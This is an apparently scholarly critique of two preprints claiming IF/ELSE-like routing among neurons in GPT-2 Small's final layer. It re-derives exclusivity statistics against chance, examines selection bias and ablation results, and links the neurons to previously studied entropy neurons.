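| N2600 | Subject pronouns, in combination with N2821 | Concrete reference | Fires on "$", dates and names, but rarely on "natural" or "social" |

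The two labels for N2361 are compatible. Those for N2 are hard to reconcile, because punctuation often marks the clause boundaries where the neuron is now supposed to be silent. N2460 was first labeled as firing on content words, but its newer examples are mostly function words. The description of N2123 has changed from firing mostly on common words and punctuation to responding to word fragments. The April firing rule may explain some of these changes, but if so, the labels depend on the choice of threshold.

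The April figures also show that a consensus neuron is much easier to describe by the tokens on which it is off. N2928 fires on 91.4% of all tokens, so even a word on which it always fires activates it only 1.09 times as often as the average token (1/0.914). N2600 fires on 79.2% of all tokens but only 1.8% of occurrences of "natural", a 44-fold difference. "Usually off on certain abstract adjectives" is therefore a better-supported description of N2600 than "concrete reference".

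The labels for the three bit patterns have a similar weakness. The word "had" is an example for the first two patterns, and "a", "and" and "the" are examples for the first and third. Word class alone can't explain why the same word appears under different patterns. The past-tense label is the least convincing, because "had" is past tense but is an example only for the two patterns in which N1829 is off. To support that label, Balogh would need to show that "the" occurs more often in past-tense passages when N1829 is on than when it is off.

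### The function-word explanation that Balogh withdrew

Balogh had already rejected a similar explanation in his study of larger models. His gates for GPT-2 Medium seemed to separate function words from content words, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.62 across layers. But function-word status barely correlated with linearisation loss itself in layer 1 (0.002) or layer 23 (0.05).

He also listed 221 tokens that seemed to need the nonlinearity in layer 12. Each occurred at least ten times in the test portion of WikiText-103 and had an average linearisation loss above 0.05. He then looked for the same tokens in other text:

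| New text | Listed tokens found | Still above 0.05 | Correlation of average losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other Wikipedia articles | 149 | 47 (31.5%) | 0.041 |
| LAMBADA, passages of fiction | 100 | 22 (22.0%) | −0.062 |

In the other Wikipedia articles, 40 of the 149 tokens had a negative average, meaning that the linear map improved the prediction. Balogh concluded that the function-word pattern came from regularities in one body of text and recommended testing such explanations on a second as standard practice. Both of his preprints on routing use only WikiText-103, so neither tests its labels on a second body of text.

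However, the lists are noisy, so they may exaggerate the failure. One occurrence with a loss of 0.6 and nine with a loss of zero are enough to put a token on the list. In layer 12, 5% of occurrences have a loss above 0.45, so the chance of at least one among ten occurrences is about 40% if they are independent. Many tokens may have been listed by chance, and their average loss would then be lower in new text. The correlations also cover only listed tokens, so they don't reflect any difference between listed tokens and the rest of the vocabulary.

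The two studies also use different models and measures of need. The residual depends only on the text up to the current token, while linearisation loss also depends on the next token, so it can vary even when the layer does the same thing. Pattern 00010000 could therefore identify function words reliably in any text, even if function words have no consistent linearisation loss.

The failed lists don't refute the grammatical reading of the bit patterns. But they weaken the inference from "this pattern occurs on function words" to "function words need a correction here", because a large residual doesn't show that the nonlinearity improves the prediction. They also show that a grammatical explanation that seems convincing on one corpus can fail on another.

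### How reliable neuron descriptions are

Other work gives more reasons to distrust labels based on top-firing tokens. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which annotators looked for common themes in sets of sentences. They found a theme in 80% of sets that most strongly activated a single coordinate of the model, 82% of sets for random directions, and 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. The samples were small (25 coordinates and 33 random directions), but finding a theme still doesn't show that a particular neuron is a meaningful unit. Annotators also gave one coordinate three incompatible descriptions when they used three different bodies of text.

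The same control would work for the bit patterns. A researcher could choose eight neurons at random, collect the tokens for their most enriched patterns, and mix these lists with the real ones. If people who don't know which lists are real find grammatical themes in both at similar rates, then the themes are not evidence that the selected neurons differ from random ones.

Automatic descriptions have a mixed record too. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4's descriptions closely matched the behaviour of more than 1,000 GPT-2 neurons but failed for the vast majority. To score a description, a second model uses it to predict where the neuron will activate. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that part of the score can come from the arrangement of the test examples. In OpenAI's data for GPT-2 XL, each neuron's strongest examples come first.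 A rule that ignores the description and predicts activity on the first five sequences had a correlation of 0.227 with the true activations across 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions.

Chen chose that rule after seeing the data, so its advantage may be somewhat overstated. Descriptions can still contain real information. On ordinary text without such cues, another model scored 0.331 with the correct descriptions of 49 sparse-autoencoder features and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the descriptions among the features. Tests of Balogh's labels should include the same shuffled comparison.

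Descriptions based on the strongest activations also tend to miss weaker ones. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) compared descriptions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct neurons based on their weights with descriptions based on top-activating text. For examples ranked 100 to 500 by activation strength, a language model judge preferred the weight-based description to the strongest activation-based alternative in 63% to 69% of comparisons. The consensus neurons usually fire at moderate strength, so their strongest examples are a poor sample of what they do.

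### Testing the grammatical reading

A part-of-speech test would give counts instead of impressions. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) runs a simple version on feedforward neurons in Llama-3-8B. It uses half of the data to find neurons associated with verbs, nouns, adjectives and adverbs, then trains a classifier on the other half to check the association. The tags are for the next word, not the current one. Tagging the next word would also be worth trying in GPT-2 Small's last layer, since that layer's output is used only to predict the next token. A pattern that appears on "a" and "the" may have more to do with an upcoming noun than with articles.

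Bondielli and colleagues add a control for memorised words. They trained classifiers to predict part of speech from the features of a sparse autoencoder for Llama-3-8B, using a corpus of 252,284 tokens with gold-standard grammatical tags. They then gave every word type a random tag and trained the classifiers again. A classifier that only recognises individual words should do as well with random tags as with real ones. They conclude that memorising words can't account for how well the features predict part of speech. Each category involves a group of features rather than a single one, and related categories share some features. This result is for trained features in a much larger model, so it doesn't settle what GPT-2's neurons do, but it makes one neuron per grammatical role look unlikely.

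For GPT-2 Small, the test could start with words that appear under more than one pattern. A researcher would tag every "had" as an auxiliary or a main verb and check whether the proportions differ between 00010000 and 01010000. Because the word is the same, any difference would come from context. Repeating the comparison on resampled documents would show how stable the result is. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also uses resampling, to give each neuron a set of possible concepts instead of a single label.

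The text should also separate explanations that usually predict the same firing. *Position* (2026) argues that an explanation should predict behaviour on data where the proposed mechanism still applies but the competing shortcuts fail. For N1829, a test could compare present-tense stories with past-tense technical reports. If the neuron fires on function words in the stories but not the reports, it responds to narrative more than to tense. The opposite result would favour tense.

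## Testing the patterns against chance

In GPT-2 Small's last layer, the exception neuron, N2123, is 93% to 98% exclusive with each of the seven consensus neurons. This is the best-known figure for the layer, and Balogh calls it "a hard IF/ELSE in the learned weights". It needs a comparison with chance, because a neuron that rarely fires will have high exclusivity with almost any neuron that usually fires.

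### How much exclusivity the firing rates produce

N2123 fires on 11.3% of tokens and N2 on 78.3%. If they fired independently, both would fire on 0.113 × 0.783 = 8.85% of tokens, and at least one would fire on 80.75% (0.113 + 0.783 − 0.0885). Their exclusivity would be 1 − 8.85/80.75, or 89.0%.

In the data, both neurons fire on 18,259 tokens and at least one fires on 429,427, so their exclusivity is 95.7%. The excess over the 89% expected by chance is real but hard to interpret, because two neurons with these firing rates can't score below 85.6%. They would score that if N2123 fired only on tokens where N2 was also on (1 − 0.113/0.783).

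Conditional firing rates are easier to read. The table gives them for all seven pairs, along with the correlation between the two on/off bits, which is 0 for unrelated neurons. Everything in the table except the observed exclusivity is calculated from the published counts.

| Neuron | Exclusivity with N2123 | Exclusivity if independent | Firing rate when N2123 is on | Firing rate when N2123 is off | Correlation |
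|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 95.7% | 89.0% | 32% | 84% | −0.40 |
| N2361 | 94.5% | 89.2% | 39% | 76% | −0.27 |
| N2460 | 96.8% | 89.0% | 25% | 86% | −0.47 |
| N2928 | 96.0% | 88.9% | 33% | 94% | −0.57 |
| N1831 | 97.8% | 89.2% | 15% | 76% | −0.42 |
| N1245 | 97.2% | 89.0% | 22% | 86% | −0.50 |
| N2600 | 92.8% | 89.6% | 40% | 59% | −0.12 |

N2 fires on about 32% of the tokens where N2123 fires. Under a hard IF/ELSE, it would fire on none of those tokens and on all the others. Neither neuron fires on another 14% of tokens, which exclusivity leaves out. Exclusivity also ranks the pairs badly, putting N1831 first even though N2928 has the strongest correlation. N2600 is only weakly related to N2123, although its exclusivity of 92.8% sounds nearly perfect.

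### Why the p-value doesn't help

Balogh reports a p-value below 10^−300 for the N2 pair and concludes that the exclusivity is "near-deterministic". But with 500,000 tokens, even a trivial departure from independence gives a tiny p-value. N1602 also had a tiny p-value, although its firing rate was only 1.7 points higher than usual when N2123 was strongly active.

The tokens also aren't independent. If a neuron's firing at any two positions in the same 1,024-token sequence had a correlation of just 0.01, the whole sample would give about as much information about its firing rate as 44,500 independent tokens. Even with only 488 independent tokens, one per sequence, a correlation of −0.40 between neurons would have a p-value near 10^−18, so the association certainly exists. But neurons that all read the same input vector were never likely to fire independently, and rejecting independence doesn't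 make an association of −0.40 deterministic.

### The consensus gradient

The March preprint's central result is how N2123's firing rate and the size of the layer's output change with the consensus level. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Consensus level | Share of tokens | N2123 firing rate | Average output norm | Share of N2123's firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194.1 | 19% |
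| 1 | 3.8% | 83.6% | 155.5 | 28% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 126.1 | 19% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 102.4 | 11% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 88.6 | 10% |
| 5 | 19.1% | 4.5% | 82.3 | 8% |
| 6 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 76.2 | 4% |
| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70.0 | 1% |

Both columns fall at every step. N2123's rate drops by 94.3 percentage points in all, and the output norm at level 0 is 2.77 times the norm at level 7.

This gradient largely follows from the pairwise figures, so it isn't much stronger evidence than they are. Suppose that, once we know whether N2123 is on, the seven neurons fire independently of each other at the rates in the previous table. Although each association is moderate, together they imply that N2123 would fire on more than 99.9% of tokens at level 0 and fewer than 0.1% at level 7, with its rate falling at every step in between. The real gradient is slightly flatter, presumably because the seven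 neurons partly duplicate each other.

In the table, N2123 fires mainly when most of the seven consensus neurons are off, though about a third of its firing happens with three or more of them on. This doesn't fit Balogh's description of it as a "consensus monitor" that fires when the other neurons fail to agree. The seven agree completely at level 0, where they are all off, and are most evenly split at levels 3 and 4. A detector of disagreement would fire most at those two levels, where N2123 fires on 24% and 10% of tokens.

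The share of tokens at level 0 is more striking than the gradient. If the seven neurons fired independently at their overall rates, they would all be off on about 23 tokens in the sample (arithmetic), but they are all off on 11,358. So they tend to switch off together far more often than their firing rates explain.

### What the controls rule out

The March preprint has three checks on these numbers. The first compares the real neurons with 1,000 random sets, each containing seven neurons that fire on more than 50% of tokens and one that fires on 1–10%.

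| Measure | Real neurons | Random sets that did better |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the exception neuron's firing rate | 94.3 points | 0 of 1,000 (best: 53.5 points) |
| Ratio of output norms, level 0 to level 7 | 2.77 | 10 of 1,000 |
| Average exclusivity | 95.8% | 220 of 1,000 |

More than a fifth of the random sets had higher exclusivity, so the headline exclusivity figure is not unusual for neurons with this mix of firing rates. Balogh accepts that high exclusivity is partly a base-rate effect and bases his argument on the gradient. No random set matched the gradient in 1,000 trials, so the true share that would match it is probably below 0.3%.

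The random sets aren't quite matched to the real one, though. N2123 fires on 11.3% of tokens, which is too often to qualify as the rare neuron in its own control. Rarer neurons have an advantage on exclusivity. One that fires on 4% of tokens would have about 96% exclusivity with an independent partner that fires on 74.5%. Rarer neurons have a disadvantage on the gradient, because firing on fewer tokens limits how large a share of any one level they can cover. If level 0 held 10% of tokens, a neuron that fires on 5% of tokens could fire on at most half of the tokens in that level.

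The second check repeats the analysis on a GPT-2 Small with random, untrained weights. N2123 fires on about 78% of tokens at every consensus level, the output norm is flat at 2.0, and average exclusivity is 81.7%. This rules out GELU and the layer's shape producing the gradient by themselves. But unit 2123 and the seven units with the consensus neurons' numbers are arbitrary choices in an untrained network, so a fair comparison would require searching that network for its own best eight neurons. Its exclusivity figure also isn't comparable with the trained network's, because N2123 fires seven times as often in the untrained network.

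The third check is a bootstrap, which resamples the data 10,000 times with replacement and recalculates the results each time. The 95% intervals are 93.8 to 94.7 points for the range, 2.73 to 2.81 for the norm ratio and 95.8% to 95.9% for exclusivity. The gradient fell at every step in all 10,000 samples.

The interval for the range is about as narrow as the standard formula for independent tokens gives (±0.4 points), so the bootstrap probably resampled individual tokens. In April, Balogh resampled whole sequences, which is better because it accounts for similarity between neighbouring tokens. Both versions keep the same eight neurons in every resample, so they measure how precisely we know the gradient for those neurons in this kind of text, but not whether the way he found them made a steep gradient likely.

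### The selection problem

Balogh selected the eight real neurons for their large firing-rate shifts but selected the random sets only for their overall firing rates. This difference in selection gives the real set an advantage in the comparison.

We can roughly estimate the size of that advantage from the published rates. We divide the tokens into three groups by residual norm: the bottom 25%, the middle 70% and the top 5%. We then give each of the eight neurons its actual firing rate in each group and assume that the neurons fire independently within a group. In this model, the neurons are related only because their firing rates all change between the same groups of tokens.

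By calculation, N2123 would still fire on about 81% of tokens at level 0 and about 5% at level 7, a range of about 75 points, which is well above that of the best random set. The seven consensus neurons would all be off on about 5,250 tokens, nearly half the real number. So selecting neurons for a shared shift can by itself produce most of the gradient and a wider range than any random set in the control.

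The gradient mostly follows from the firing-rate shifts that Balogh used to pick the neurons, so it isn't a second, independent discovery. The result still isn't an artefact, because the shifts are large and a search can't find neurons like these in a layer that doesn't contain them. The actual range is also 19 points wider than the model's, which suggests some further relation within the groups.

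The link to output norm is even less surprising, because sorting tokens by residual norm also partly sorts them by output norm. Neurons selected for separating large residuals from small ones will therefore usually separate large outputs from small ones too.

N2123 may also have helped to create the groups that led to its own selection. But Stolfo, Wu and colleagues had already picked it out without sorting tokens into groups, in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024). They looked for neurons in the last layer with unusually long output vectors but little direct effect on the relative scores of possible next tokens, and studied six of these "entropy neurons" in GPT-2 Small. The paper names N584, N2123, N2378, N2870 and N2910. Four of these five, all but N2870, are also among the 27 neurons in Balogh's April program. If those 27 had been chosen at random from the layer,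 they would include about 0.04 of the five neurons on average (arithmetic).

That overlap is good independent evidence that these neurons are unusual. It also suggests a mechanical reason for the norm gradient. When a neuron with a long output vector fires strongly, it makes the layer's output longer unless other neurons cancel it. If the neuron fires rarely, a linear map will predict the extra length poorly, so the tokens on which it fires will move up the residual ranking. The search then finds the neuron because its own output helped to put those tokens in the top group. In the April preprint, Balogh attributes 54% of the output norm on the exception path to five Core neurons, including N2123 and N2910.

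A larger output doesn't necessarily mean a more important computation, either. Stolfo and colleagues found that entropy neurons write almost entirely in directions that the final conversion to token scores maps to nearly zero. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), increasing one such neuron's activation sharply increased the scale that the final normalisation divides by, but largely preserved the order of the predicted tokens. The output norm at level 0 could therefore be high partly because such neurons are on.

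To test whether N2123's own contribution to the residual explains its shift, one could remove its term, a_i u_i, from the layer's output, refit the linear map and sort the tokens again. If the shift were still near 80 points, that contribution couldn't explain it.

### A fairer control

A control for circular selection has to repeat the selection, not just the final measurement:

1. Split the text by article, so that no article contributes to both halves.
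2. On the first half, fit the linear map and sort the tokens by residual norm. Select the neuron whose firing rate rises most in the top group and the seven whose rates fall most.
3. On the second half, measure the consensus gradient and norm ratio for those eight neurons.
4. Shuffle the group labels in the first half and repeat the selection and held-out measurement, preferably 1,000 times.

In the last step, shifting all the labels in a sequence by the same random number of positions, wrapping around at the end, is better than reassigning them token by token. Shifting breaks the link between labels and tokens but keeps runs of neighbouring labels together.

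Balogh's token lists failed on new text, which shows why separate articles matter. In that experiment, the average linearisation loss for "On" was 0.37 in Wikipedia text and 0.06 in fiction. The neuron shifts in layer 11 are much larger relative to their noise, so they will probably pass this test.

They should also easily exceed the results from shuffled labels, since chance shifts are much smaller in a sample this large. It matters more whether *any* meaningful division of the tokens would give a similar gradient.

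One test would be to repeat the procedure with tokens sorted by something with no intended connection to nonlinearity, such as word frequency or the position of x along a random direction. It would again take the top 5% and bottom 25%, select eight neurons and measure the gradient on held-out articles. If these sets often reached ranges near 94 points, the consensus structure would be an ordinary result of contrasting two different kinds of token. If they stayed near 50, sorting by the residual would be finding a distinction that the other sorts miss. Balogh doesn't report such a comparison.

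### The overlap within the Core group

The April preprint makes a similar claim about neurons that fire together rather than separately. Its measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both neurons fire divided by the number on which at least one does. This equals one minus exclusivity, so it has the same problem with firing rates. The five Core neurons, which Balogh describes as a "fused mega-neuron", have pairwise similarities of at least 0.91, with a maximum of 0.998.

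He compares the similarity of 0.998 with about 0.90, the value for two independent neurons that each fire on 95% of tokens. But the Core neurons' firing rates range from 90% to 100% on tokens where N2123 is strongly active, and two independent neurons that each fired on 99.9% of tokens would also have a similarity of 0.998. Without the firing rates for that pair, we can't conclude from the similarity that they are fused.

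The overlap has an even simpler problem if he measured it only on tokens where N2123 is strongly active. N2123 fires on all of those tokens by definition, so its similarity with any other neuron is just that neuron's firing rate on those tokens. His firing rates suggest that he did restrict the tokens this way. N2123 counts as on for 70.9% of all tokens under the April rule, while the other four Core neurons seem to fire on about 90% or more, so its similarity with them over all tokens could hardly exceed 0.8.

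The untrained network isn't a useful baseline here. Its highest similarity is 0.53, which is what two independent neurons would have if each fired on 69% of tokens. The difference between 0.53 and 0.998 could therefore come entirely from firing rates. For neurons that are nearly always on, measuring how often they are *off* together would be more informative.

Better evidence of shared firing comes from a pair in another group, N584 and N2378, which have a similarity of 0.889. The preprint's table of individual rates shows them firing on 8.3% and 7.4% of the tokens where N2123 is strongly active. These rates imply a similarity of about 0.04 if the two neurons fire independently, and a maximum of 0.89. So on these tokens, N2378 fires almost only when N584 does. Balogh gives conflicting rates for this group, but even if both neurons fired at the group's stated minimum of 35%, chance would give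 a similarity of only 0.21.

### The table that conflicts with the exclusivity

The April enrichment table seems to contradict the main March result. In the April table, five of the seven consensus neurons (Balogh doesn't name them) fire 0.96 to 1.01 times as often when N2123 is strongly active as they do overall. In March, the ratios for all seven were 0.22 to 0.71. Neurons with ratios near 1 aren't meaningfully exclusive with N2123, yet the April preprint repeats the 94.3-point range from March.

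The p-values in that table can't resolve the conflict. They are above 0.05 for these five neurons, but the one-sided test detects only increases, so a consensus neuron that switched off completely whenever N2123 fired would get a p-value near 1.

The change of firing rule probably explains much of the disagreement, and it could explain all of it for N2. To do so, it would have to raise N2's rate on N2123's tokens from 32% to at least 85%. That would add 6 points to N2's rate over all tokens, which is within the 10 points that the April rule adds.

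The April rule can't explain the result for N2928, because it adds only 4.2 points to the neuron's overall firing rate. Even if every added token were among the 11.3% on which N2123 fires, N2928's rate on those tokens would rise only from 33% to about 70%, a ratio of 0.77. The same calculation gives N1245 a ratio of at most 0.92.

The problem remains even if these two are the consensus neurons missing from the group of five. The table also has a row for 15 remaining neurons, with ratios from 0.98 to 1.01. Only 14 of the program's other neurons are left for that row, so it must include at least one more consensus neuron. At least six of the seven consensus neurons therefore have ratios of 0.96 or above, and those six must include N2928 or N1245.

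The two tables might be consistent if the April calculation used a smaller set of tokens. April gives 11.3% as the share of tokens on which N2123's activation exceeded 1.0, but in March the share was 6.2%. In a set that small, the added activations could raise the ratios further. Otherwise, one of the tables must contain an error or measure something different from its description. Recording the signed activations of all seven neurons on the tokens where N2123 exceeds 1.0 would settle the matter. If the March account is right, most of the seven should be at or below 0.1 on most of those tokens.

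## Testing whether the patterns cause anything

A bit pattern can be far from chance and still have no influence on what the model does. To test for influence, a researcher has to intervene in the model. The main options are to delete the layer's whole output at tokens with a given pattern, to remove the named neurons, or to change the pattern by switching neurons on or off. Only changing the pattern tests causal routing directly, but nearly all published experiments on GPT-2 Small delete the layer's output or remove neurons.

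### Deleting the layer at each consensus level

In his March preprint, Balogh set the entire output of layer 11 to zero and measured the damage at each consensus level. Layer 11 is the last layer, so no later attention layer can carry the change to other positions, and each deletion affects only the next-token prediction at its own position. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

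| Consensus level | Perplexity with the layer | Perplexity without it | Increase | Loss increase | Loss increase per 100 units of output norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 7.7 | 43.3% | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 7.3 | 9.7 | 32.6% | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 12.2 | 16.1 | 31.6% | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 20.3 | 25.7 | 26.7% | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 19.5 | 23.3 | 19.1% | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 39.1 | 46.0 | 17.6% | 0.16 | 0.20 |
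| 6 | 49.3 | 56.5 | 14.7% | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 7 | 39.5 | 43.5 | 10.1% | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| All | 32.3 | 37.7 | 16.9% | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The damage falls at every step, which Balogh presents as causal validation of the routing. This result is good evidence for descriptive routing, since the consensus level predicts how much the layer helps. But it isn't evidence for causal routing, because the deletion leaves the neurons' on/off states unchanged.

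Output size is a likely confound. The average output norm is 194 at consensus level 0 and 70 at level 7, so deleting the layer at level 0 changes the residual stream much more. Per unit of norm, the damage stays between 0.18 and 0.23 from level 0 to level 6, with no steady trend, and only level 7 is clearly lower. Dividing by the norm is a crude correction, because loss needn't rise in proportion to it. A better check would compare tokens with different consensus levels but similar output norms.

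Deleting the layer also removes more than the routing claim calls for. The claim is that tokens at level 7 need only linear processing, but setting the output to zero removes the linear part as well. An experiment that matched the claim would replace the layer with its best linear fit and measure the linearisation loss at each level. Balogh doesn't report this for GPT-2 Small.

Most of the layer's total benefit comes from tokens with high consensus. Levels 5 to 7 hold 74% of tokens and account for 61% of the total loss increase, while level 0 accounts for 5% (arithmetic). This is hard to reconcile with his description of the layer's contribution at high consensus as noise.

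### How the layer can lower the average probability and still help

That description comes from other measurements of the same deletion. The KL divergence measures how much the next-token distribution changes when the layer is deleted, and is zero if nothing changes. The probability ratio compares the correct token's probability with and without the layer. A negative change in rank means the layer moves the correct token closer to the top. The last column comes from the April preprint, which uses a different firing rule, so its levels contain different tokens.

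| Consensus level | KL divergence | Probability ratio | Change in rank | Change in mean probability (April) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.414 | 1.15 | −33.9 | +0.187 |
| 1 | 0.338 | 1.08 | −45.1 | +0.094 |
| 2 | 0.315 | 1.05 | −22.4 | +0.045 |
| 3 | 0.290 | 1.03 | −12.3 | +0.030 |
| 4 | 0.238 | 0.97 | −8.4 | +0.014 |
| 5 | 0.222 | 0.94 | −9.9 | −0.004 |
| 6 | 0.206 | 0.90 | −13.4 | −0.014 |
| 7 | 0.212 | 0.85 | +4.9 | −0.020 |

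At level 7, the layer lowers the mean probability of the correct token, yet removing the layer raises perplexity by 10.1%. These results seem to contradict each other, but they average different things. Mean probability depends on absolute differences, while perplexity depends on ratios. Two made-up tokens reproduce both results almost exactly:

| | Correct token's probability with the layer | Without the layer |
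|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Token B | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Mean probability | 0.255 | 0.275 |
| Perplexity | 5.70 | 6.32 |

The layer lowers token A's probability by 0.06 and raises token B's by 0.02, so the mean probability falls by 0.02. But token B's probability rises by 40% while token A's falls by only 12%, so the average loss is lower with the layer. Removing the layer raises perplexity by 11%.

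The layer probably does something similar at level 7, lowering some high probabilities and raising some very low ones. A histogram of the changes for individual tokens would show whether it does. The published ratio of 0.85 must be either a ratio of average probabilities or a median, because the layer lowers the average loss by 0.096, which means the average of the ratios for individual tokens must be at least about 1.10 (e^0.096 ≈ 1.10).

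Training minimises loss, so a layer that lowers both loss and mean probability is not malfunctioning. The layer also improves accuracy at level 7. In April, Balogh found that it moved the correct token into first place on 7,674 of 77,950 tokens and out of first place on 3,530, a net gain of 5.3 percentage points. The worse average rank in March is weak evidence against this, since a few tokens that move thousands of places in a vocabulary of 50,257 can dominate the average.

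These results undermine Balogh's proposal to skip the layer at full consensus. He expects this to save computation and improve predictions on those tokens, and he leaves the effect on overall perplexity to future work. For the March firing rule, that effect can be calculated from his March table. Level 7 holds 25.9% of tokens, and skipping the layer there raises their average loss by 0.096. This raises the average loss over all tokens by 0.025, and perplexity by about 2.5%. Skipping the layer at levels 5 to 7, where it lowers mean probability in the April data, would raise perplexity by about 10%.

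In return, skipping the layer at level 7 would save about 2% of the model's feedforward arithmetic, since it affects a quarter of tokens in one of twelve layers. The April rule puts 38% of tokens at level 7, so both the saving and the harm from skipping would probably be greater. A linear map fitted to level 7 tokens might preserve much of the layer's benefit with less computation, but that would be linearisation, not the outright bypass he proposes.

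### Removing the named neurons

Balogh also tested N2123 on its own. Setting it to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.1% at every consensus level, even at level 0, where it fires on 94.7% of tokens. Forcing it on at consensus tokens made as little difference. He concludes that the neuron is diagnostic rather than causal, meaning that it reflects the level of consensus but doesn't determine the model's predictions.

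This is the only published experiment on these patterns that changes one of the bits without deleting anything else. Its result contradicts the same preprint's statement that N2123 "triggers the full nonlinear computation", which was already implausible given the layer's architecture.

N2123 could still affect individual predictions, because perplexity depends only on the average loss across tokens. If removing the neuron raised the loss by 0.05 on half of all tokens and lowered it by 0.05 on the rest, perplexity would stay the same even though every prediction had changed. Balogh also doesn't give the value at which he held N2123 on. A value of 0.2 would count as on but add very little to the output.

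In April, he removed the groups of exception neurons in his 27-neuron program by setting them to zero:

| Neurons removed | Number | Change in perplexity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5 | +0.2% | +0.1% to +0.4% |
| Differentiators | 10 | +1.3% | +0.9% to +1.7% |
| Specialists | 5 | −0.3% | −0.6% to −0.1% |
| All exception neurons | 20 | +2.1% | +1.6% to +2.5% |

Removing all twenty neurons raises the loss about 13% as much as deleting the whole layer does (calculated from the March figure for the whole layer), although they make up only 0.65% of the layer. Such a large effect from so few neurons isn't surprising, because several of them have very long output vectors. Balogh doesn't compare them with other neurons whose output vectors are similarly long, so we can't tell whether their membership of a routing program has anything to do with the increase in loss.

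Removing the Core group raises perplexity by 2.4% at low consensus but lowers it by 0.4% at high consensus, a difference that the average hides. This supports the modest causal claim that the Core neurons help on some tokens and slightly hurt on others, but it doesn't show that the consensus neurons determine which tokens those are.

The table leaves out the seven consensus neurons, and neither preprint reports the effect of removing them. Because these neurons define the consensus level, removing them would be the most obvious first test of whether that level has any influence.

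### A neuron effect with a traced mechanism

Stolfo and colleagues' study of entropy neurons is a useful comparison because it traces a causal path through some of the same neurons. Their sixth entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small, N1611, also belongs to the routing program, so three of the five Core neurons (N2123, N1611 and N2910) and two of the Differentiators (N584 and N2378) are entropy neurons. Neither of the routing preprints cites the study.

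The mechanism depends on the final layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its standard deviation before the model converts it to logits, the scores from which it calculates token probabilities. If a neuron adds a long vector in a direction that the conversion nearly ignores, the vector barely changes the logits directly. But it increases the standard deviation, so every logit shrinks by the same factor. In this made-up example, which leaves out the normalisation's learned bias, the factor is 1.5:

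| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original logit | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Original probability | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Logit after shrinking | 2.67 | 1.33 | 0 |
| New probability | 75.0% | 19.8% | 5.2% |

The ranking stays the same, but the model becomes less confident. The loss rises by 0.14 if token 1 is correct and falls by 1.19 if token 3 is correct. A layer that reduces confidence in this way could lower the mean probability of the correct token and still improve perplexity, as layer 11 does at high consensus. N2123 can't be the main cause there, because it hardly ever fires at level 7, but other neurons could have a similar effect.

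Stolfo and colleagues measured how much of a neuron's effect passes through the divisor in the final normalisation by running each ablation in two ways. They replaced the neuron's activation with its average over 25,600 tokens of web text, first letting the normalisation respond and then keeping its divisor at the original value. The results did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For the six entropy neurons the difference was large, and in some cases only a small part of the effect remained when the divisor was fixed. They also averaged the absolute change in loss, so that increases and decreases on different tokens couldn't cancel out.

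The weights support the same explanation. The matrix that converts the residual stream to logits has 768 singular values, which measure how strongly it passes on each of 768 perpendicular directions. The values drop close to zero from about the 755th onwards, so the matrix nearly ignores the last few directions, and the entropy neurons write in these directions.

The researchers also traced part of what activates these neurons. They gave the model the same 100 tokens of text twice in a row, which usually makes the second half easy to predict. N2378's activation rose during the repeat. Holding it down to its first-half average cut the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%, so the neuron had been making those predictions less certain. They then forced an attention head that detects repetition to attend only to the first token, and N2378's activation fell from about 9 to about 4. N2123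 also became less active when they disabled that head.

The trace is incomplete because, for five of the six neurons, including N2123 and N2378, the signal from the attention head seems to pass through other components that the study doesn't fully identify. The normalisation path explains about 80% of the strongest entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, but only 30–40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B.

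These findings suggest why the Core group provides 54% of the exception path's output norm but changes perplexity by only 0.2%. Three of its five neurons write mostly in directions that barely affect the logits. Balogh instead interprets the group's output as a reset towards words such as "the" and "and", which the rest of the model then overrides. But any vector gives some tokens higher scores than others, so a list of its top tokens doesn't show that the scores are large enough to matter. Similarly, the main effect of N2378 may be to flatten the whole distribution, rather than to suppress wrong candidates as Balogh describes.

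He has some evidence for the reset. For "In 1969, astronauts landed on the", the top prediction was "moon" before the layer, became "the" after adding only the Core neurons, and returned to "moon" after adding the rest. Ten of twelve prompts followed this pattern. Unlike in the simple example above, shrinking the logits in the real model can change their order, because the normalisation's learned bias adds a fixed amount to each logit, and this counts for more when everything else shrinks. Repeating the experiment with the divisor fixed would show whether the Core neurons favour "the" directly.

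The consensus neurons may have a similar role. Balogh reports a cosine of 0.838 between N2123's output vector and the average of the consensus neurons' output vectors. If N2123 writes almost entirely in directions that the conversion to logits ignores, then roughly 70% (0.838²) of that average vector's squared length must lie in those directions too. The high cosine is also evidence against the two sides of the switch doing very different things, since much of N2123's output is in the same direction as what the consensus neurons add when they are on.

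However, the two studies may have prepared the weights differently. Stolfo and colleagues subtracted each output vector's mean, which the final normalisation removes anyway. Without that subtraction, a shared mean could inflate the cosine. Repeating the calculation with the means subtracted would be quick.

### What to put in a neuron's place

Both routing preprints remove neurons by setting their activations to zero, which is a poor choice for neurons that are usually on. Replacing activation a with a constant c adds (c − a)u to the layer's output, where u is the neuron's output vector. The average squared size of that change is proportional to

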